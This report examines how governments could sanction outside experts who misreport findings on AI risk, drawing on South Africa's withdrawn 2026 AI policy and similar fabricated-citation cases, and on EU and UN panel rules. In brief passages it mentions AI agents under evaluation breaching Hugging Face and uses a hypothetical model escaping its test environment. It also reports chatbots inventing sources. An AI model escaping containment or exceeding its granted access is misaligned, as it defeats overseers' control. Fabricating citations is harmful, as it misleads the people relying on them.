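# Sanctions for misreporting by experts who advise governments on AI risk

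## What misreporting is, and what sanctions are meant to do

Governments get much of what they know about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) from people outside the civil service, including scientists on official panels, organisations that test AI systems, and academics who testify or take contracts. Their findings help governments decide which systems to regulate and how strictly. A government can penalise an expert who reports false results in several ways. The two penalties that bear most directly on advice are exclusion, which is a ban on serving as an adviser or reviewer for a government body, and a funding bar, which is a ban on receiving public grants or contracts. Nobody has studied whether such penalties make AI advisers more honest or only send the dishonest ones to other outlets, so the evidence has to come from fields that have punished false reports for longer, such as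 medicine and finance.

### Who advises governments on AI risk

In this report, an adviser is a person outside the normal civil service who gives a government expert findings or judgments, whether on a panel, under contract or as a witness. The most visible advisers sit on standing panels. The United Nations has a panel of 40. According to the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel's first thematic brief dealt with a breach of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, by AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating. The European Union has a panel of 60, whose members serve renewable 24-month terms. According to the European Commission, their tasks include alerting its AI Office to systemic risks and advising the office on how to evaluate general-purpose models.

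Governments also run their own AI safety institutes, which test models, sometimes jointly. Institute staff who are public employees are subject to ordinary civil service discipline, so exclusion matters less for them. It matters more for evaluators (organisations or people outside a developer who test an AI system and report on its risks) and for individuals a minister appoints as advisers.

All of these people produce results that a government can rarely check for itself. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the problem to the companies that build the most advanced models. They hold the data, the logs and the access to the model, so they largely control what gets tested, who tests it, who pays and what becomes public. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed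 independent evaluators in their laboratories with nearly the same privileges as employees, but disputes over publication quickly followed. Results also become harder to check over time because each one belongs to a single version of a model. Once the developer has replaced that version, a rerun on the new one neither confirms nor refutes the old result.

A panel of honest experts can give a government a false number, because even an expert named on a report may not have seen the test run. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) records what each member did in the three published joint exercises of the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing for a 2025 exercise, translated test data into Kiswahili and earned co-authorship, but the documents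 don't show it running any models. Similarly, *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the UN panel warns about developers assessing their own systems but relies heavily on evidence from developers.

### Misreporting and its neighbours

Misreporting means knowingly or recklessly stating false results, or leaving out results so that the rest misleads. Suppose an evaluator gives a model twenty chances to break out of a sealed test environment, and the model succeeds four times. Reporting that it never succeeded would be stating a false result, and describing only the sixteen failures would be a misleading omission. An evaluator who knows that the logging software tends to lose successful attempts, but reports the count without checking, is reckless. Exaggerating the result, for example by reporting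 twelve successes, is also misreporting.

Honest error, dissent and conflict of interest are not misreporting. If the software loses the four successes and nobody had reason to suspect it, the evaluator has made an honest error. If the evaluator reports four out of twenty but argues, against the rest of the panel, that the risk is tolerable, the evaluator is dissenting. If the evaluator reports four out of twenty while owning shares in the developer, there is a conflict of interest, which is a financial, professional or personal tie that could bias advice, whether or not the advice is false.

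The nearest legal category is research misconduct, the term in US federal rules for fabrication, falsification and plagiarism. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Falsification* (2024), part of the US health department's rules for the research it funds, defines falsification to include "omitting data or results such that the research is not accurately represented". That wording would cover the evaluator with the sixteen failures. A companion provision, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Recklessly* (2024), ties recklessness to indifference toward a known risk of fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Research misconduct and misreporting overlap only partly, because a plagiarist's results can be true, and a witness who gives a parliament false test results is misreporting even where no research rule applies.

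Proving misconduct is probably harder in AI than in medicine. Before its 2024 revision, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) required any finding of misconduct to show a "significant departure from accepted practices" of the research community, and to show intent, knowledge or recklessness. AI evaluation does not yet have many accepted practices to depart from. Kalkar and colleagues report that there are not yet standards or institutions for establishing an evaluator's competence or a method's validity.

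The Office of Research Integrity's *Guidance on Honest Error* (2025) contains the US health department's advice to universities and other institutions on telling an honest error from a false report. Investigators should check whether the researcher's other papers and grant applications have similar problems, whether the mistake is scientifically plausible, whether most of the errors moved the data toward the hypothesis, and whether the researcher took reasonable steps to correct them. An institution does not have to disprove honest error if there is no evidence of it. These tests are sensible, but most of them need raw data, which in an AI evaluation may belong to the developer.

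Overstatement is a borderline case of misreporting. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. It concludes that a high score supports the claim that a model can answer hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, but gives very little support to the claim that the model has graduate-level reasoning ability in general. Two advisers could report the same true score and disagree about the larger claim, and the one who was wrong would not have misreported anything unless they knew of results that undercut the claim and held them back. Overstatement can be intentional or unintentional, as the paper notes, and a reader of the final report usually cannot tell which.

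Dissent also needs protection, because a misreporting rule broad enough to cover dissenters would lead panels to hide more of their disagreements. Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel's preliminary report for presenting a consensus among forty experts and acknowledging disagreement with little more than a remark that no member endorses every point. They argue that such a panel is valuable because it makes disagreement visible.

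Matt Clifford's resignation shows how a conflict of interest can end an official role without any misreporting. Clifford, a former AI adviser to the British prime minister, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research with public money. The science minister, McDonald (2026), gave the timeline in a letter to Parliament. Officials learned on 31 July 2026 that Clifford intended to take a job at Anthropic. In August they agreed with the interim permanent secretary, the department's top civil servant, that Clifford would stay out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and that information from ARIA could not be used to Anthropic's advantage. The appointment became public on 2 September. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), the job covered Anthropic's dealings with governments outside North America.

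Two days later Chi Onwurah, the MP who chairs the Commons science committee, objected in a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). She wrote that Clifford's plan to keep both posts "creates a clear conflict of interest" and asked what would stop commercially valuable information from leaking. He decided to resign on 6 September. McDonald let him stay as interim chair until 6 November on stricter terms, including no new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic. Stan notes that The Guardian described Clifford as forced out, while Clifford presented the decision as his own.

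Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026) traced the resignation to an MP's concern about a conflict of interest, and nobody alleged false results. Conflicts of interest are usually handled by disclosure and recusal, with departure as the fallback. Using departures from official posts to measure punished misreporting would therefore wrongly include this case.

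### The sanctions and their purpose

The table runs from the mildest sanction to the most severe.

| Sanction | Who can impose it |
|---|---|
| Correction or retraction of the report | The journal or body that published it, often at the request of an employer or funder |
| Reprimand | The employer, the funder or the government body that appointed the adviser |
| Supervision of later work | The employer, or a funder as a condition of a grant |
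| Exclusion from advisory roles | The government body that appoints or hires advisers |
| Funding bar | The public agency that awards grants and contracts |
| Repayment of funds | The funder, through the courts if need be |
| Loss of licence | The licensing authority, where the work requires a licence |
| Dismissal | The employer |
| Prosecution | Public prosecutors, if the conduct is a crime |

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Research Misconduct Issues* includes most of the milder sanctions on the list, such as a ban on advising the US Public Health Service. Separate regulations govern the funding bar, which is called debarment in the US. Some of the sanctions are still largely theoretical for AI evaluators. Licensing has only just begun, in California for example, and a bar on public grants has little effect on an evaluator whose income comes from developers.

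The order of severity is also only approximate. Bouville (2008), in *Crime and punishment in scientific research*, found that the effect of a one-year funding bar depends on facts unrelated to the offence. It has no effect on someone who has retired or is about to take a sabbatical. A five-year bar forces a researcher to find another occupation, so it is in effect permanent.

The purpose of a sanction is often unclear. Bouville discusses a case, earlier described by the science writer Philip Ball, in which a South Korean bioethics committee refused to let Hwang Woo-suk resume stem cell research because of his past wrongdoing. Ball wondered whether the committee feared that Hwang would do it again, thought he had not been punished enough, or worried about how approval would look. Each reason reflects a different purpose and would justify a different penalty.

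A sanction can reduce misreporting in three ways. Incapacitation removes the person from the role, so they can no longer misreport in it. Specific deterrence makes the sanctioned person misreport less afterwards. General deterrence makes other people misreport less because they know of the sanction. Displacement can offset all three if misreporting falls in the sanctioned channel but rises in another, such as industry work, the media or another regulator.

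US health rules lean toward incapacitation and repair. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Administrative action* lists protecting public health, promoting research integrity and conserving public funds as aims, but not deterrence, and the provisions on sanctions describe their purpose as "remedial". The health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) justifies funding bars as a way to keep bad actors from receiving further federal awards. It found that 86% of referrals for such action between fiscal years 2015 and 2019 led to a suspension, a debarment or another administrative measure. Still, when officials choose a penalty, they also consider whether the person shows remorse or blames others. These factors sound more like punishment than repair, though they could also be read as predictions of whether the person will do it again.

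### When exclusion deters

The logic of deterrence fits in one line. Let *V* be the value of the advisory role to the expert and *g* the gain from misreporting, perhaps a lucrative relationship with a developer. Assume that the expert keeps *g* whatever happens. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities both catch and exclude the expert, and *W* the value of the best outlet still open after exclusion. Honesty is then worth *V*. Misreporting is worth *g* + (1 − *p*)*V* + *pW*. Subtracting one from the other, exclusion deters the expert when

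*g* < *p*(*V* − *W*).

Suppose an expert gains *g* = 20 from misreporting and the advisory role is worth *V* = 100, in any unit. If exclusion leaves the expert with nothing (*W* = 0) and has probability *p* = 0.1, the expected loss is 10, which is less than the gain, so the expert is not deterred. At *p* = 0.3 the expected loss is 30, which is enough to deter. But if an excluded expert can move to an outlet worth 60, the expected loss at *p* = 0.3 falls to 0.3 × 40 = 12, which is not enough. Deterrence then requires *p* to exceed 20/40, or 0.5. If the outlet is worth 80, even certain exclusion does not deter. A good outside outlet therefore weakens deterrence, and it also gives the excluded expert a place to continue misreporting.

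The quantity *p* is smaller than it looks, because someone must notice a false result, an investigation must prove it, and the government must then exclude the expert. If each step has a 0.5 chance of following the one before, *p* is about 0.13. With *g* = 20, that is too low to deter misreporting even when *W* is zero. The obstacles to checking AI results lower the chances of the first two steps. The chance of exclusion may also be low. Kalkar and colleagues describe the pool of qualified evaluators as small, and a government with few substitutes has a reason to forgive.

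*V* can also shrink over time. If a full two-year term is worth 100 and that value accrues evenly, an expert with six months left has only 25 to lose, and at *p* = 0.3 the expected loss is 7.5. The prospect of renewal restores some of *V*.

Bouville compares a plagiarist whose article nobody read with a careful scientist whose honest mistake led millions of people to take a harmful drug. Only the plagiarist is guilty of misconduct, so harm cannot be what distinguishes misconduct from honest error. Punishing honest error also weakens deterrence. If honest experts face exclusion with probability *q*, honesty no longer guarantees *V*, and the condition becomes *g* < (*p* − *q*)(*V* − *W*). With *p* = 0.3, *q* = 0.15 and *W* = 0, the right-hand side halves to 15, and a sanction that used to deter no longer does. This is a realistic worry, because Bouville warns that once an error has come to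 light, everyone thinks the researcher should obviously have spotted it. Investigators are therefore likely to find negligence too often.

The values for AI advisers are guesswork. The market for their skills suggests that *W* is often high. Clifford had a senior post at a developer before he gave up his public one, though he had done nothing that called for a sanction. But *W* also depends on reputation. Evaluators and company staff often move in the same circles, and in a field that small, news of a proven false report may shut an expert out of private jobs as well as public ones. The model also leaves out conscience, which presumably keeps most experts honest whatever the value of *p*.

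### Measuring displacement

The displacement rate is the rise in misreporting elsewhere divided by the fall in the sanctioned channel. Suppose a panel starts excluding experts who misreport, and misreports on it fall from 10 a year to 4, while misreports by the same group of experts in other outlets rise from 5 to 8. The displacement rate is 3/6, or half. Total misreports fall by 3, from 15 to 12, so counting only those on the panel would overstate the improvement by a factor of two. The count also treats all misreports as equally harmful. A false result that moves from an official panel to a trade magazine probably does less harm, but one that moves to a regulator with weaker checks might do more.

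Each effect needs its own evidence. To measure specific deterrence, researchers would compare experts who return after a ban with similar offenders who were only reprimanded. For general deterrence, they would check whether misreporting by unsanctioned experts falls after a rule takes effect but not in a comparable body without the rule. Measuring incapacitation requires estimating how often the excluded expert would have misreported in the role and subtracting how often the replacement does. For displacement, researchers would have to track excluded experts into their later work and check it as closely as the panel checked the earlier work. In all four comparisons, researchers observe only the misreports that somebody catches, so a new sanction that arrives together with closer checking can make misreporting appear to rise while it is falling.

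No one has counted misreports by any AI panel or group of evaluators, before or after a sanction. The UN General Assembly passed the resolution creating its AI panel only in August 2025.

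## South Africa's draft AI policy of 2026 and its invented sources

South Africa published a draft national AI policy in April 2026 and withdrew it sixteen days later because some of the research in its reference list did not exist. Civil servants faced discipline rather than outside advisers, but the case is one of the few in which a government had to decide how to respond to false evidence in its own AI policy.

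### From Cabinet approval to withdrawal

The Cabinet approved the draft on 25 March, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The Department of Communications and Digital Technologies published it in the Government Gazette on 10 April and gave the public two months to comment. The draft would have created a national AI commission, an ethics board, an AI safety institute and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI, according to acts.co.za's *Withdrawal of Draft National AI Policy* (2026).

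On 24 April the organisation Article One wrote to the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, about problems with the draft. The next day the news site News24 reported that the draft cited fictitious research. The fullest account of what followed is Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references*, which covers a parliamentary hearing on 26 May and reports that at least six of the 67 references were fake. Malatsi's own figure, in *Malatsi Tells Parliament Department Only Caught AI-Hallucinated Citations After Media Exposé*, was "up to a maximum of six". The fakes looked plausible. TechCentral's *Two more officials suspended over AI policy debacle* (2026) notes that they named real journals, and authors who had never written on the topics cited.

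When News24 asked the department for proof that the articles existed, officials said they were looking into "minor referencing discrepancies" that did not affect the substance of the policy, according to The Citizen's *Minister Malatsi takes the heat after reports of using fake, made-up research*. But on 26 April Malatsi withdrew the draft. In a statement reprinted in the law firm Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All*, he called the failure "not a mere technical issue" and wrote that the most plausible explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He also promised "consequence management", the usual South African phrase for holding officials to account, "for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance".

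### The investigation and the new draft

Four days later the department's director-general, Nonkqubela Jordan-Dyani, announced that two officials, whom she did not name, had been suspended as a precaution. Moyo (2026), in *Two officials suspended over botched draft AI policy*, quotes her as blaming "the irresponsible use of AI tools". At the May hearing she said the two had since acknowledged using ChatGPT to edit the draft policy without disclosing it at the time. She traced the references to a document from Chile that officials had translated from Spanish and used as background. But when the committee's chair asked whether the fictitious references in the policy came from that document, she would not confirm that they did.

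Jordan-Dyani told MPs that the investigation was nearly finished and that the department meant to conclude the process within 60 days, or by late July. In mid-July, SABC News' *Malatsi expects revised AI policy report within weeks* still described the two as suspended and the investigation as under way. The department had promised to communicate an outcome, but none appears to have become public since.

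All the evidence suggests that department officials drafted the text, and nothing on the public record suggests that a contractor or outside expert wrote any of it. The newspaper Rapport, citing unnamed government sources, reported that the investigation focused on two senior officials in the department. According to *Two Senior South African Officials Identified in AI Hallucination Probe*, it remained unclear whether they were the two under suspension.

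In May, Malatsi then appointed a review panel of seven outside experts, chaired by Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist at the University of the Witwatersrand. Its members are unpaid and had to declare conflicts of interest. The panel recommends real sources to replace the invented ones, assesses the draft's positions and gives a final opinion on whether the new text reflects its advice (Mzekandaba, 2026, *Government sets target for 'revised' AI policy*). The department still writes the policy.

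The new draft is late. The department first aimed to bring it to Cabinet by November 2026 and publish it in January 2027. According to *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft*, the department now aims to bring it to Cabinet by March 2027, and the drafting team had until 30 November to give the minister a text. MPs expected an update on 17 November, but they deferred the item because the official responsible for the policy told them she had no mandate to lead the delegation.

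### Who was within reach of discipline

Drafting began in 2024, and the text went through many versions, internal review, the minister's office and the Cabinet without anyone in the government catching the invented sources. Malatsi told Schutters, for *Hallucination-free (hopefully)* (2026), that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft on. That feedback evidently did not cover the references, and his later explanation is the headline of Whitehead's *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'* (2026). Outsiders found the fakes within fifteen days of publication, a month after Cabinet approval.

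Only two officials were disciplined. The ministers who approved the draft answered for it in Parliament and the press but faced no formal penalty, because public service rules apply only to employees. ITWeb reported that MPs at the hearing worried the two officials were scapegoats. Malatsi conceded that the department had "both a systems challenge and equally a people challenge", and Jordan-Dyani said she did not want the process to be punitive.

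Employees can also leave before a slow investigation ends, much as an excluded adviser may have a job waiting in industry. In an unrelated case, South Africa's social development department told MPs that it could not discipline a former director-general over an irregular appointment because he had retired, according to The Citizen's *Pule's department admits governance failures as officials escape discipline*. The department was asking the state's lawyers whether criminal charges were possible instead.

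The seven panel members would be even harder to punish if their advice turned out to be false, because they have no salary from the department and no employment contract with it. The minister could presumably remove them, but the deterrence condition compares the gain from misreporting with the value of the role, and for them that value is almost entirely reputational. The risk of losing it may be enough to deter well-known academics.

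A second department, Home Affairs, had the same problem in the same week. News24 found more than 100 fabricated references in its white paper on citizenship and immigration, and the department also suspended two officials. Unlike the communications department, it hired two law firms to run the disciplinary process and review earlier policy documents, according to BusinessTech's *Officials suspended over fake AI sources in government policy*. Reviewing old documents does much more than suspending two people to show officials that a fake reference remains a risk to them long after publication.

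### Whether careless use of a language model is reckless

No one has suggested that the South African officials knew the references were false, so they misreported only if they were reckless. That depends on whether the drafters knew that language models invent sources and went ahead without caring whether these references were real.

Courts have dealt with this question more often than governments have, because lawyers keep filing briefs with invented citations. The Straits Times' *ChatGPT invented fake police testimony in murder appeal* describes the case of Stephen Aarons, a New Mexico defence lawyer whose brief in a murder appeal contained testimony from witnesses who did not exist. Aarons had given ChatGPT a transcript and other case materials and expected a reliable summary. He said he had not understood how far the program could make up facts, and called the error an honest mistake.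 In September 2026 the state's Supreme Court held him in contempt for failing to verify the filing, fined him US$5,000 and said it would refer him to a disciplinary board.

The US Justice Department has applied similar standards to its own staff. ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026) reported in November that the department's internal ethics office had referred two department lawyers for possible bar discipline over their use of AI. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ watchdog flags own lawyers over AI fabrications, lies to court* (2026), summarising Bloomberg Law's reporting, adds that one of them also made false statements to a court about the AI use, which is misreporting on any definition.

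The legal cases apply only partly to policy drafters. A lawyer vouches to a court for the contents of a brief, so failing to check them is itself an offence, whatever the lawyer knew about chatbots. Drafters have no such clear duty. The communications department began to formalise its rules on disclosing and checking AI use only after the scandal, which makes it harder to show that the drafters broke an accepted practice.

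How the references got into the draft also matters, and that is still unsettled. Someone who asked a chatbot for supporting literature in 2026 and pasted in the answer without looking up the titles would have been reckless, because the risk was common knowledge by then, especially among people writing AI policy. Someone who asked ChatGPT to polish the prose and did not notice that the reference list had changed would have been careless. Copying references from a translated document without opening them is a long-standing bad habit in academia, and would be negligent even without AI.

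The department did not consider the use of AI to be misconduct. It objected to the combination of concealing that use and failing to verify the sources. Concealment is the more serious of the two, because the reviewers would have had a reason to check the reference list if they had known that a language model had worked on the text. But it is not clear that the two officials hid anything deliberately, since nobody seems to have asked.

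### Deloitte in Australia and a US health report

False references of this kind have appeared in other countries too. Bhattacharya (2026), in *Fake citations, nonexistent studies*, collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments. In one episode from 2025, the drafters were a private firm, and in another from that year they were close to the head of government.

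In July 2025 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published a review by the consultancy Deloitte of the system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The contract was worth about A$440,000. Christopher Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher, noticed that the review credited a colleague with a book she had never written, and the Australian Financial Review reported the errors in August. The review also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. In October a corrected version disclosed the use of a GPT-4o tool, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations stood. Because Deloitte was a contractor, the government could have tried to exclude it from later work, but it does not appear to have done so. Deloitte kept the rest of the fee, and its main loss was probably bad publicity.

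The US case moved faster than South Africa's, and those responsible faced lighter consequences. On 22 May 2025 a commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published the "Make Our Children Healthy Again" assessment of childhood illness, with more than 500 references. A week later the news outlet NOTUS reported that seven of the cited studies did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, listed as an author of one of them, said she had not written it. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the administration replaced the references but insisted that the substance was unchanged. The Washington Post found signs in some of the links that OpenAI's software had been used. The administration did not say who had compiled the references, and no one appears to have been penalised. The commission continued its work and published its strategy that September.

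### Catching a false reference and a false test result

Readers outside the government exposed all three documents, each within about two months. Reference lists are unusually easy to check because anyone can look up a title in a few minutes without the author's permission. If a reader of the South African draft had checked ten of its 67 references at random, the chance of finding at least one of the six fakes would have been 64%. With twenty checks, it would have been 89%. If ten readers had each checked five, the chance that at least one of them found a fake would have been about 99%. Seven fakes in a list of 500 are harder to find, since ten random checks would find one only about 13% of the time. But a widely read report has many readers, and some of them know the literature. Rudge, for example, noticed a strange book attributed to a colleague.

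These figures are probably too optimistic for government documents in general. They apply only when somebody checks the sources, and the three cases are known only because somebody did. Nobody knows how many other policy papers contain invented sources that no reader has checked. The Home Affairs review of old documents could give a first estimate if the department publishes the results.

Even near-certain detection does not make punishment likely. South Africa's minister took about a day to confirm that the references were fictitious. After more than seven months, no finding has been published on who was responsible or what their state of mind was.

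A false test result on an AI model would be much harder to catch than an invented source, because a reader cannot look it up. Someone would have to repeat the test with the same tasks and supporting software, on a version of the model that may no longer be available. Even then, the rerun may prove little. In the earlier example, a model escaped its test environment four times in twenty. If the evaluator reported no escapes, a rerun would probably expose the false report, since a model that succeeds a fifth of the time fails twenty times in a row only about once in a hundred. But if the evaluator reported two, a second evaluator who saw four could not tell whether the first had lied, because the same model would escape twice or less in about one honest run out of five.

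Chance might explain a discrepancy in an evaluator's count, but not a reference to a book that does not exist. To prove that the evaluator had changed the count, investigators would need the logs of the original test.

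## What the EU and UN scientific panels on AI can do to a member

The AI panels that the European Union and the United Nations appointed in 2026 both have rules about members' ties to industry, but neither appears to have a published rule about members who report false results. If investigators used logs to prove that an evaluator on one of these panels had changed a count, someone would have to decide whether the evaluator could stay on it.

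### The EU panel and its alerts

Article 68 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, provides for the EU panel. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets its working rules. The European Commission, the EU's executive, chooses the members, and at least four-fifths of them must come from the EU or closely associated countries such as Norway.

The panel mostly gives advice, but it has one formal power, which is to send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. An alert is a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or meets the legal criteria for systemic risk. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), the Commission can respond by demanding documents from the developer, evaluating the model and requesting changes. It can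 also classify the model as one with systemic risk, which requires the developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A false alert could therefore be expensive for a developer, while a dangerous model could stay in use if the panel gives false reassurance.

The Commission can also appoint a panel member to evaluate a model on its behalf. This role probably offers the best opportunity to misreport, because the member produces test results instead of commenting on other people's.

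### The grounds for dismissal

Under the general dismissal clause, Article 4(2) of the regulation, the Commission may dismiss an expert who resigns or who no longer meets the conditions in Articles 10 and 13 or in Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which imposes a duty of professional secrecy. Dismissal is optional, so the Commission can keep an expert who has broken the rules. It can also replace one quickly, because qualified applicants who missed out on a seat go on a reserve list. It therefore has less reason to forgive an expert than a government with few alternatives does. But the replacement serves only for the rest of the term, and the regulation does not bar a dismissed expert from applying for the next one. The Commission would presumably reject the application, but this is still a weaker sanction than a ban for a fixed number of years.

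Under Article 10, which covers independence, experts serve in a personal capacity and may not delegate their responsibilities "to any other person". They may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider if this could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that might reasonably appear to compromise them, including those of close relatives, and update the declaration when circumstances change. If an expert breaks any of these rules, Article 10(5) allows the AI Office to take "all appropriate measures", including dismissal. The ban on delegating to another person would not cover delegating to a chatbot, as happened in South Africa.

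Article 13 requires experts to keep what they learn through the panel confidential and to follow the Commission's security rules. Article 13(4) gives the Commission the same open-ended powers against an expert who leaks confidential information.

Under Article 11, experts commit to acting in the public interest. They must also answer messages from the chair and secretariat, and put in the effort needed to finish their tasks on time "to the best of their ability". The article sets no sanction for failing to do so, and Article 4(2) doesn't mention it. An expert who did no work could point out that the regulation gives no ground for dismissing them.

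The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) adds that the Commission may dismiss members who are "no longer capable of contributing effectively to the group's deliberations". This would cover a member who stopped attending meetings. It might also cover a member who had lied about a test, on the argument that nobody could rely on their contributions again, but that stretches a phrase that seems to be about capacity. The regulation also ranks above the call, so a dismissed expert could argue in court that the Commission had no power to add a ground for dismissal.

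| Conduct by a panel member | Rule broken | Clause allowing dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a contract with an AI provider that could affect independence | Article 10(2) | Articles 4(2) and 10(5) |
| Leaving a relevant interest off the declaration | Article 10(3) | Articles 4(2) and 10(5) |
| Leaking confidential documents | Article 13(1) | Articles 4(2) and 13(4) |
| Ignoring messages and missing deadlines | Article 11(2) | None in the regulation, but the call's wider ground probably applies |
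| Reporting a test result that the member knows is false | None that names it | None in the regulation, and the call's wider ground is doubtful |

The regulation uses the word "accurately" once, in selection criteria that require applicants to be able to work "diligently, accurately and objectively". Article 4(2) doesn't refer to those criteria. The AI Act obliges panel members to be impartial and objective, and a member who invents a result is neither. But Article 10(5) applies only to the duties in the first four paragraphs of Article 10, which concern ties, declarations and delegation. A lawyer for the Commission could probably build a case for dismissal from these provisions, but there is no clear rule to deter an expert from slanting a result.

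### Other ways to act against a member

The panel's rules of procedure could fill the gap. Members adopt them by simple majority on a proposal from the secretariat. The rules must cover how members carry out tasks, how Articles 10 to 13 apply and how voting works, and the panel can add other subjects. The regulation requires the Commission to publish the rules online, but the Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, has only the members' biographies and declarations. The declaration of commitment that every member signed is unlikely to help, because Article 11 sets its content. Members promise to act in the public interest and to observe the principles in Articles 10 to 13. Lying about a test would break that promise, but there is no penalty for breaking it.

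For each task, the Commission appoints a rapporteur to lead the work and two contributors, and only these members are paid. It could also stop appointing a member it distrusts to these roles and decline to renew their term, without proving anything or giving a public reason. But it could do the same to an honest member whose opinions it dislikes.

For paid work, the EU's general financial rules may offer something close to a funding bar. They allow the Commission to exclude people from EU contracts and grants for grave professional misconduct, normally for up to three years. It is unclear whether a false finding by an unpaid panel member would count. Most members work in academia, so their universities could also investigate them, but university misconduct rules are written for research and might not cover confidential advice to a regulator.

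The gap is narrower than it looks in the table, because some people who misreport do it for someone else. If a developer paid a member to hide results, Article 10 would cover the payment as a tie. The Commission could then dismiss the member by proving the payment, without proving anything about the results. The clauses don't cover misreporting with other motives. An expert might exaggerate a danger to win support for stricter rules, or hide a finding that contradicts their own published work.

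There are reasonable grounds for leaving the accuracy of members' findings out of the dismissal clauses. The Commission is a political body that decides whether to act against developers. If it could dismiss experts for inaccuracy, members might fear losing their seats over an inconvenient conclusion. A clause limited to knowing or reckless falsehood would reduce that danger, particularly if someone other than the AI Office decided whether a member had breached it. US federal rules on research misconduct use roughly that standard.

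The checking is lopsided in the same way. The secretariat is responsible for finding and managing conflicts of interest, and the AI Office compares applicants' declarations with public information such as their publications. Applicants must list five years of jobs, consultancies and research support, as well as shareholdings above €10,000, and sign on their honour that the information is true and complete. The regulation doesn't assign anyone to check a member's results. In the deterrence condition, *p* is therefore probably much higher for an undeclared consultancy than for an invented test result.

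The Commission publishes each expert's declaration of interests only while the expert is a member, asks search engines not to index it, and keeps applicants' data only for the panel's term of office. No rule requires the Commission to announce a dismissal or give its reasons. A dismissed expert's name would disappear from the list of members, but a later employer might never learn why, and a dismissal that other members had not heard about could hardly deter them.

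### What a majority vote can catch

An alert needs the support of a simple majority of the panel's members, so with 60 members it needs 31 votes. A lone member who invented a danger would struggle to get an alert issued, because they would have to persuade 30 colleagues, some of whom specialise in testing models.

A panel vote is less of an obstacle to misreporting if the other members cannot see the evidence. At least a third of the panel, or 20 members, must back any request for the Commission to obtain documents from a developer, but only the rapporteur and the contributors may read those documents. With two contributors, the other 57 members would have to rely on those three people's account when they vote. The regulation also requires the panel to set rules for voting by "silence procedure", in which members who raise no objection before a deadline count as agreeing. If the panel used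 that method for alerts, an alert could pass without most members having read it closely.

The vote also protects much better against false alarms than against false reassurance. In the earlier example, a model escaped from its test environment four times in twenty. If its evaluator sat on the panel and reported twelve escapes, 30 other members would have to agree before an alert went out. If the evaluator reported none, there would probably be no draft alert to vote on. Other members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but they would need their own evidence.

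As a further check, the AI Office has two weeks to evaluate a complete alert and decide whether to act. That is enough time to question the reasoning but probably not to repeat a difficult test. The panel can correct or withdraw an alert through a secure online system. Correcting an alert has no consequences for whoever caused the mistake, which suits honest errors. If a falsehood was deliberate, the Commission would have to work out which of the 31 or more members who voted for the alert knew it was false.

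### The medicines agency and false declarations

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, has relied on outside experts for much longer. Since 2012 it has had a breach-of-trust procedure, revised in 2015, for experts who file incorrect or incomplete declarations of interests. Broadly, the agency asks the expert for an explanation and decides whether the failure was serious enough to destroy trust. If so, it ends the expert's involvement in its work. It can also review assessments the expert took part in.

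Regulation 2025/454 has no equivalent steps. It doesn't specify who investigates a panel member or what happens to the opinions that a dismissed member helped to write. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights would oblige the Commission to hear the expert before dismissing them, but the Commission would have to improvise the rest. The agency is also more open about experts' ties. Tucker and colleagues note that it has a searchable database of individual experts' declarations.

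Still, the EMA procedure has the same limit as the panel's dismissal clauses. It punishes false statements about an expert's interests but not about a drug, so an expert who declared every interest and then misdescribed a trial would not have breached it.

A court case helps to explain why EU rules concentrate on ties. Before the Commission set up the panel, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, warned it in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI providers would successfully challenge decisions if the panel was not objectively impartial. It cited a March 2024 judgment in which the EU's top court annulled the refusal to approve D&A Pharma's drug for alcohol dependence, because the EU's medicines agency had consulted an expert group that included someone with a link to a competing product. A company can therefore get a decision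 annulled without proving that the conflicted expert changed it. Thirty honest panel members might outvote one who makes a false claim, but a court could still annul the Commission's decision because a member had an undeclared contract.

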